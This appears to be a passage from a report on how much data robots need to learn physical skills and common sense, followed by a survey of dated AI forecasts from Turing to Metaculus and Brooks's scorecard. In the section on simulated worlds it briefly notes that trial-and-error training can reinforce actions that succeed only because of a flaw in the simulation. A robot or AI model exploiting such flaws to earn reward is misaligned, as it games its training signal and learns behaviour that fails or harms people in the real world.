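One reply to Goldberg is that human video should count as experience. Dyna's million hours come to 114 years, which would shrink the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 900. Goldberg considered using video but doubted it would work, because software can't recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. He raised a similar objection to simulators, which work well for robots that fly or walk but poorly for robots that handle objects. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

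Goldberg prefers to begin with conventional engineering. Programmers already know how to calculate arm positions and plan paths from geometry and physics. Combining those methods with learned ones can make a robot reliable enough to be useful commercially, and it then collects data as it works. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot time in four years this way while sorting over 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in the argument. The data are real, but nearly all of them concern packages.

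### More rooms, not more repetitions

How much that matters is clear from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers taught robot arms single tasks, such as pouring water into a mug, from recordings that people made with hand-held grippers. They varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations, then tested each robot in eight rooms it had never seen, with unfamiliar objects. They scored it from 0 to 1 and fitted a power law to the shortfall from a perfect score:

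1 − score = β × *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of rooms, each with its own object, and β and α are constants fitted for each task. The shortfall kept shrinking as the researchers added rooms and objects. Adding demonstrations in the same rooms helped only up to a point, which with 32 rooms was about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per room.

That was enough for success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks in new rooms. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in an afternoon. From their curve, the researchers predicted that a robot placing a computer mouse on its mat would need data from 1,191 rooms to score 0.99, compared with 0.93 for 32 rooms. Those figures imply that halving the gap to a perfect score takes nearly four times as many rooms, but the researchers did not test the prediction.

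This sample efficiency is impressive, but it depended on earlier learning. The robots' vision network had already been trained on a large collection of images, and when the researchers trained it from scratch instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each robot also learned only one task, so the study doesn't show how many tasks a robot must practice before it can do a new one.

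### Learning curves for human video

Studies of human video cover many tasks at once. Ma and colleagues trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of it, then on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks, always against a plain background. They fitted the success rate to the hours of human video, *H*:

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *H*

The table shows the results, in per cent, for a version that predicts the coming video and then works out the movements to match it. In the last column, the clutter, lighting and table height change as well as the background.

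| Human video | New background | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 hours | 49.1 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4 | 32.2 |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2 | 42.9 |

The model succeeded about 88% of the time on the familiar background, with or without human video. The video helped it cope with change, which is closer to common sense than repeating a practiced movement is.

A straight line through the scores for 100 and 50,000 hours reaches 88% at about 2.3 million hours for new backgrounds and 24 billion hours when everything changes. Companies could collect 2.3 million hours within a year or two, but 24 billion would take a million people more than six years, working ten hours a day. As with the forecasts for language models, a change of method can make such a projection worthless. Ma and colleagues report that their finished model, pretrained on the same 50,000 hours, scored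 68.9% on changed scenes, and that another model that also learned from robot recordings scored 84.6%.

They also compared adding hours alone with adding hours, tasks and scenes together, and found a steeper curve when the variety grew too. The steepness is slightly misleading, because both series end with the same 5,000-hour collection, so the steeper one has to start lower. The comparison suggests that a model learns more from 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks than from 100 hours spread over 62.

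Real robots improved as well. Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *EgoScale* (2026), increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and the average completion score on difficult tasks such as sorting cards rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The robots had practiced each task from up to 100 demonstrations, so this measures skill at familiar work. The researchers also fitted the model's error at predicting human hand movements:

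error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln *D*

The paper describes *D* as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours. It makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. Even then, the line reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before that point. Because the coefficients are rounded, the 3 million figure could be off by a factor of several.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, found smaller benefits when they kept the robot data fixed and raised the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 to 1,850 hours. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one kind of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. With 240 trials per score, each difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance could explain both. Predictions of where the wrist would go improved, but predictions of finger movements didn't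 improve consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect the causes are hand-tracking errors and the difference between human and robot bodies, which fits Goldberg's doubts.

Finger data can still be useful. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. Their collection was over ten times as large as the one in *EgoStudy*, and they converted the finger positions into joint angles for the robot's hand. Either difference might explain their better result with finger data.

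Dyna's curve is the longest. Its scores on the 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video. The score rose by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video, and at that rate a score of 90% would take over 2 billion hours. But individual tasks can improve suddenly, with no sign of progress in the earlier results. The robot never succeeded at turning a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or less, but it succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

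### A thousand robots at ten hours a day

A simple calculation shows how much depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for ten hours a day:

1,000 robots × 10 hours × 365 days = 3.65 million hours a year

The fleet would pass a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours in under two days. But language models need far more words than children do. If robots needed 150,000 times as much experience as a child, close to the ratio between the words Llama 3 was trained on and those a five-year-old has heard, they would need 2.4 billion hours. The table shows how long the fleet would take at different ratios if it stayed the same size or doubled at the start of each year.

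| Exposure relative to a four-year-old's | Hours needed | Constant fleet | Doubling fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 16,000 | 1.6 days | 1.6 days |
| 1,000 times | 16 million | 4.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 times | 160 million | 44 years | 5.4 years |
| 150,000 times | 2.4 billion | 658 years | 9.3 years |

Nobody knows the right ratio, so this calculation is not a forecast. Depending on the ratio chosen, the wait could be anywhere from two days to more than six centuries. Growth in the fleet would greatly shorten the longest wait, but a fleet that kept doubling would have 512,000 robots by the tenth year.

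Human video could lower the ratio for robots. In the simulated tasks, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better against new backgrounds after 5 demonstrations per task than a model without that video did after 50. Generalist claims that its newest model can attempt a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, the model's average success rate on ten simple tasks was 59%, and it rose to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data.

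The calculation also treats every hour as equally useful. A thousand robots sorting packages in one warehouse would soon be recording more of the same, so their millionth hour would add very little. The same robots in a thousand different homes would be far more useful, but home deployments are only beginning. Understanding AI (2026) reports that a couple of companies have promised to put robots into homes by the end of 2026, but that these trials will probably be limited, with some relying heavily on teleoperation.

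### Practicing in simulated worlds

Simulators could easily produce the hours. Scientific American describes virtual robots practicing thousands of times faster than people can in the physical world. A thousand virtual robots running day and night at a thousand times normal speed would log 2.4 billion hours in about 100 days.

Accuracy is the harder problem. The newsletter that examined Dyna's claims also describes GAUGE, a test that compared three physics simulators with measured movements in 14 kinds of task. None of the simulators was accurate on every task, and the errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape. A robot that practiced clearing tables in such a simulator might correctly learn that a glass falls but get a false idea of what happens when it lands.

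Generated worlds offer more variety. Google's Project Genie, released in January 2026, turns a picture or a short description into a scene that a user can move through. It predicts what the next moments should look like instead of calculating forces. According to Mint, a system such as a robot shopkeeper could train in worlds like these for billions of hours, gaining experience that would be very hard to record in real shops. Robots seem to learn more from new rooms than from repetition, so even a generator with imperfect physics might be useful for varying the furniture and the light.

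A simulator's errors would matter most when a robot learns from the consequences of its actions. Genie's scenes last at most 60 seconds before they start to break down, and Genie doesn't generate a neighboring supermarket aisle until the user enters it. A robot trained there could learn that leaving a tap running is safe, because it would never see the kitchen flood. Trial and error can make this worse because it reinforces any action that earns a reward, including those that work only because of a mistake in the simulation.

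A generator can also leave out what its training videos didn't show. Mint gives the example of a broken freezer at the back of a shop, where the camera captures neither the fault nor the smell of rotting fish. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, avoids the vanishing aisles by building a complete three-dimensional scene at the start, which keeps the shop consistent but doesn't add the smell.

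Generated worlds are safer for testing robots than for training them. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, uses one to compare versions of its control software and reports that the results correlate highly with those in the real world. Engineers can keep checking that correlation with real robots. A wrong prediction can lead them to choose a worse version of the software, but the robot doesn't learn anything false from it.

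### Catching an egg and knowing that it breaks

Generalist uses "physical commonsense" to mean an intuition of physics "compiled into reflex and muscle memory". Most of that is manual skill, which is different from common sense. Someone who has lost the use of both hands still knows that a dropped egg breaks, and a robot could learn to catch eggs without knowing why anyone would want it to.

Robots still lag far behind people in physical skill, according to Understanding AI. In late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had robots perform 10 of 15 household challenges set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as peeling an orange. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and mostly took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. They needed 176 examples, or about eight hours of data, to turn a sock inside out. The low success rate is weak evidence about common sense, because a robot can have the right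 plan and still fail to carry it out.

Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, offered a better test case. Suppose a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper is given one with buckles. If it tries to undo the buckles and can't, it lacks skill, but if it pushes the lunchbox against the closed flap, it lacks common sense. Success rates and nearly all learning curves for robots count both simply as failures. Skill and common sense may not improve together, since in Kachaev and colleagues' tests, robot models did worse on richer concepts than the models they came from.

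Robot data should improve common sense most about weight and force, which text describes poorly. The human video that companies are quickly collecting mostly leaves these out. Ma and colleagues describe each moment with 16 numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the two hands, and these could be almost the same for a full pan and an empty one. Robots can measure how hard their motors work to lift each pan, but apart from specialized machines such as Ambi's, their recordings still amount to thousands of hours, not millions.

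## What dates have been proposed, and how have earlier ones fared?

Current forecasts of human-like AI differ by more than twenty years. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, was that an AI system would pass four tests, including one of common sense, in September 2027. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in summer 2026, still says that no robot will seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Both could be right, because a system could pass tests at a computer without being able to live among people as a dog does. Hardly anyone has forecast common sense itself, so readers need to know how much of it each target requires before they can use the date.

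### Turing's child machine

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would probably be enough. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day himself, so sixty people could do the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

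The models that hold such conversations today are much larger. A billion binary digits is 125 million bytes, and the smallest version of Llama 3 takes up about 128 times as much at two bytes per parameter.

Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain had "so little mechanism" that people could easily program something like it, and he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Pretraining resembles this plan because it starts from a nearly blank network, but it has required much more teaching than he assumed, since models train on far more words than any child hears.

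Turing also argued that the machine could do without legs and perhaps without eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that education requires only two-way communication. Her case, like that of people born blind, doesn't show that words are enough. A teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can't convey more information than the number of them given, so Turing wanted the machine to learn from language as well. The model that learned to stack blocks by trial and error had the same limitation, since it received only a score for each attempt.

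Turing expected computers to play his imitation game well by about 2000. Programs that could hold a convincing conversation on almost any subject arrived about two decades later.

### Simon, Minsky and Lenat

Later pioneers set shorter deadlines for larger goals. Two founders of AI made such predictions in the 1960s. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Programs of that time could already do things most people find difficult, such as proving theorems in logic and playing a decent game of checkers. Judging whether a shelf will hold a television turned out to be much harder to program than checkers, although it was natural to expect that programs would soon do the things everyone finds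 easy.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in which employees wrote common-sense facts and rules by hand in a logical language that a program could reason with. He expected this to take about ten years, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest mostly by reading. People were still adding statements by hand decades later. Cyc held more than 20 million by the time Lenat died in 2023, but it never became the general foundation for AI that he had planned.

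To make his forecast, Lenat had to guess how many facts common sense contains and how many a program needs before it can read unaided, because nobody knew either number. He also assumed that a system with enough facts would use the right one at the right moment, which language models often fail to do.

### Sceptics who were too cautious

Sceptics have made large errors too, mostly about what models could learn from text. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He said that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

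LeCun claimed that the information isn't in the text at all, and the model's correct sentence is evidence against that. He could reply that a correct sentence doesn't show that the model would use the fact in practice, which the car wash studies partly support, but that is a different claim. The parameter forecast by Hoffmann and colleagues failed in a similar way on WinoGrande.

The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerned a bet that two sceptics, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, offered in 2022. They bet at even odds that no more than one of several events would happen before 2026. One was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with questions from high-school to professional level. Another was a single training run that used either 10³⁰ operations or hardware worth a billion dollars.

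In February 2025, with less than a year to go, the market gave the two sceptics an 8% chance of winning. Although this was only a forecast, it shows how far opinion had moved from the even odds that they had thought attractive. The operations threshold was about 27,000 times what the largest version of Llama 3 used, so the sceptics were mainly at risk of losing on the exam scores and the billion dollars.

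### Brooks's scorecard

Sceptical forecasts about robots have done better. Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that he predicts each event will happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050. The table gives the predictions closest to everyday competence, with their status in his summer review.

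| Ability | Prediction made in 2018 | Status in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Converse with long-term context and without repeating itself | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Late, because lasting memory is missing |
| Get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration |
| Carry a package from a vehicle into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
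| Help elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one task |
| Have an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| Understand people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks says his predictions were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. The conversation forecast is an example. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of papers already published, but he had no idea that it would be language models.

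Brooks's record looks better than it is because most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than", and so come true if nothing happens. A prediction in 1950 that no robot would match a dog before 1960 would have been right, but no help in knowing when to expect one. The year 2048 is therefore the earliest date Brooks considers possible. His prediction for robots that help elderly people with several tasks gives 2028, but he thinks they are "much, much further away" than that.

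He also scores his own predictions. In the summer review, he declared the 2028 predictions about packages and elderly people correct 18 months early because he had seen no real progress in more than eight years. That lack of progress is weaker evidence than it sounds, because progress can be sudden, as it was when Dyna's robot learned to turn a key. He is probably still right, because even a surprising demonstration next month would leave little time to turn it into a product.

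Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like the predicted event but depend on people behind the scenes, and he puts Waymo's driverless taxis in it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, dozens of traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark light as a stop sign. Waymo said its cars could do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm the decision. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and stationary taxis blocked intersections. A case like this justifies the category, but having the category also makes his score depend partly on how he judges borderline cases. He has sometimes relaxed a definition in the other side's favor.

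### What a four-year-old can do with a door

Brooks's reasons for the dog forecast are more informative than the date. He points out that a child of three or four can walk through a cluttered house for the first time, open a door with an unfamiliar handle and close it safely behind them. A nine-year-old can climb out of a van and carry a light package up a staircase they have never seen. Humanoid robots that dance and somersault have practiced those movements for the exact floor they perform on, and a towel on the ground might make them fall.

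Much of this is balance and manual skill rather than common sense. He also requires a robot that looks after someone to know what will be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday and what has probably changed. That is closer to common sense, because it takes everyday knowledge about people and objects combined with a memory of the particular household.

Brooks thinks current training leaves out the forces and feedback that make a body matter. Since 1991 he has called a robot "situated" if it responds to the world as it is at the moment, and "embodied" if it also experiences the physical effects of its own actions. A machine with an expressive face that chats with visitors is situated but barely embodied. In his view, developers who train robots from images reduce them to "apps with legs and arms". This criticism applies to the large collections of human video, which mostly leave out force.

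He goes further, saying that machine learning won't supply the sense of force needed to lift a frail person out of bath water, because the problems lie in design, materials and engineering. The evidence for this claim is weaker, since learning methods have had very few recordings of force to train on, and it isn't clear what they could do with millions of hours.

Brooks has relevant experience and a commercial interest. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His current company, Robust AI, sells warehouse robots that a person can steer by a handle, the kind of modest, carefully engineered machine he recommends.

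### Forecasts from founders

Other people who say language models lack something essential have companies trying to supply it. LeCun's AMI Labs builds world models, and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs builds three-dimensional scenes because she thinks AI needs to understand space. If they are right, progress depends on how soon their methods work, and their arguments about what text lacks don't establish when that will be.

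Brooks considers world models a reasonable goal but objects to one popular way of building them, training a model on agents playing video games. Programmers have already written a model of the game's world into its source code, so he calls it "wacky" to spend millions of dollars relearning it. The objection is fair if the aim is to reproduce the game, but weaker if the game is practice for a method that will later learn from real video, because the real world has no source code to read.

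In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He said that models generalize much worse than people do, meaning that they cope badly with situations unlike their training. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, had told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could work like an employee, was about ten years away. One of his reasons was that current models don't keep what they learn on the job. Karpathy's own company works on education, so it has less at stake in the forecast.

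### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. The less demanding one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, which a user named Anthony posted in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four things that a single system has to do:

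- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, at the standard of an existing competition called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

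The early title called a system that met this list an artificial general intelligence, while the current one calls it "weakly general". Comparing AGI forecasts from 2020 with those from 2026 therefore requires checking that the term means the same thing in both.

Only the Winograd item tests common sense directly, and it is no longer much of an obstacle now that Jev has passed 90% on WinoGrande. One person answering alone may well score below 90% on this item, which casts doubt on Metaculus's claim that a typical college-educated person could easily meet every criterion.

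The other items may take longer for reasons that have little to do with common sense. Montezuma's Revenge keeps running while the player thinks, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3. In the Turing test, a judge can ask for something that the system's developer forbids, and a refusal would reveal that it is a machine. The developer might have to remove some of those restrictions before the system could pass, and may never want to.

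The more demanding question is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, it requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. The system must also average at least 90% on MMLU, score highly on a programming test, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. The question does not require a Winograd test.

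The table shows how the median forecasts on the two questions have moved.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Forecast dates for general AI can shift too quickly to be a good basis for planning. Between July and October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the one for general AI moved almost two years earlier. GPT-6 Astra's results in September may have contributed.

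The middle half of the October forecast for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, so forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance to dates that had already passed. This is possible because, under the early rules, the date that counts is the day someone first publicly describes a system that meets the criteria, even if the judges confirm it later.

### Is the difference a delay for robots?

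It is tempting to read the last column of that table as the extra time that physical ability will take. That would be right if the robot were the only important difference between the two questions, but the longer and tougher Turing test is important too. Each question resolves only when a system meets its last remaining criterion:

date for general AI = the latest of the dates for the conversation, the model car, the expert questions and the programming

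If a robot builds the car in 2028 but no system passes the two-hour conversation until the end of 2030, the median would be exactly right even though the robot caused none of the delay. The difference between the two questions could also understate how far behind the robot is, if systems could do everything that matters in 2025 but a technicality about the Turing test held up the weaker question until 2027.

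Assembling the model car is also a weak test of common sense. The instructions supply the plan, so the robot mostly has to see small parts and handle them accurately. It needs to succeed only once, so it would pass even if it broke fifty kits first. Someone who needs help in the kitchen wants almost the opposite, a machine that rarely makes stupid mistakes, even if it is seldom clever.

A third Metaculus question shows the effect of definitions especially clearly. Forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a "general" AI that can assemble a model car. Adding medians is only approximate, and just 357 people had answered the third question. Still, the most likely explanation is that many forecasters picture a superintelligence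 that cannot handle physical objects.

### A later date without a robot

Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 gave a much later date, even though their target involves no physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert put AGI at 2050, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, put it at 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is strict, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

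Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls before 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% on these figures, so AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The estimate is approximate because medians from a group of people don't multiply exactly. An unconditional version of the forecast would widen the existing gap of about twenty years between it and the Metaculus forecast.

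Robots can't explain that gap, because the earlier forecast includes a robot and the later one doesn't. The professional standard explains some of it, since a system with the common sense of an ordinary adult could still be a mediocre tax lawyer, and to count it would have to outperform nine in ten tax lawyers. The rest may come from who answered, since a website anyone can join attracts people with a particular interest in AI.

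Older surveys of researchers gave dates similar to those from the institute's panel. Metaculus cited one in which half the researchers expected a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth expected the chance to reach 50% only in 2100 or later.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

Bets are more useful than surveys in one respect, because the two sides have to agree on what would settle the question. In 2022, Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI didn't exist by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, offered to bet against it. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and Musk would have won if AI succeeded at three of Marcus's five tasks by the end of 2029.

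The first task was to follow a movie well enough to explain what the characters are doing and why. The others were to:

- read novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, going beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to someone who isn't an expert;
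- translate any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check.

In early 2025, forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of completing the task about novels before 2030 and a 90% chance of completing the one about proofs, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They put the chance of AI completing more than two tasks at 96%.

The proof task looks closest to being met. AlphaProof already writes proofs that a program checks step by step, but translating an arbitrary published proof, which leaves out steps its author thought too obvious to write down, is a different task. The novel task is harder to judge than the 99% figure suggests. A model may have read many reviews of any famous novel, so a fair test would need an unpublished one, and Marcus and Wadhwa don't say how many wrong answers a model could give and still answer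 "reliably". The coding task is also hard to judge, because it is very difficult to show that 10,000 lines contain no bugs.

Of the five tasks, cooking is the furthest from being achieved. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has to guess which drawer holds the knives, notice that the pan handle is hot and use yogurt when there is no cream. Robots still fail at many short household tasks, and by summer 2026 Brooks had not seen one that could find its way around a cluttered home. An AI could meet three of the other four tasks and win the bet for Musk without being able to cook. That would show that AI is good with text and perhaps film, but it would leave open the task that depends most on physical common sense.

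### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus found an opponent for a later bet in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if a panel judges that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if Marcus wins.

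The stakes show how confident Brundage was. If *p* is his chance of winning, he breaks even when

*p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000

which gives *p* ≈ 0.91. Marcus, by contrast, needs only a 9% chance of being right to make the bet worthwhile. In early 2025, a group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage 17%. At that probability he should expect to lose about $16,000 on average:

0.17 × $2,000 − 0.83 × $20,000 ≈ −$16,300

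That group was small, and its forecast is now old. Systems have improved a great deal since then, and the bet has more than a year left.

A win for Marcus would be weak evidence about AI's common sense. The tasks come from two of his essays, one on criteria for AGI and one on intelligence "on par with leading humans", and most people with common sense couldn't do eight things at that level either. A win for Brundage would be stronger evidence, although a system might complete eight tasks without doing the ones that depend most on everyday knowledge.

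### The same forecasts, sorted by target

The table arranges the current forecasts by what they predict, from tests at a computer to robots among people.

| Target | Forecaster and date of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, a Turing test, school math and one video game | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 (median) |
| Eight of ten demanding tasks | Brundage, in his bet with Marcus | By the end of 2027 |
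| Learning as well as a person does | Sutskever, November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 |
| Working like an employee | Karpathy, October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Beating most professionals at all non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Learning freely across many subjects, as children do | Dupoux and colleagues, 2026 | "Probably decades away" |
| A two-hour Turing test, expert questions, programming and a model car | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 (median) |
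| An affordable robot that gets around almost any home | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2035 |
| A robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Brooks, 2018 | Not before 2050 |

Some forecasts seem to conflict only because they are about different things. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036, while the median forecaster on Metaculus expects a robot to build a model car by November 2030. Brooks is talking about machines that people can buy and rely on, whereas the Metaculus forecast requires only one success, which could happen in a laboratory with a special gripper.

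Forecasters also disagree when they are predicting the same thing. Brundage and the forecasters who gave him 17% were considering the same ten tasks, panel and deadline. Metaculus forecasts for general AI also vary widely among people who have read the same criteria. The middle half runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a span of eight and a half years. That is much wider than the difference between the medians for the site's weaker and stronger questions, which is three years and two months. A year earlier the middle half spanned nearly 17 years, and almost all the narrowing came from people giving up on the later dates.
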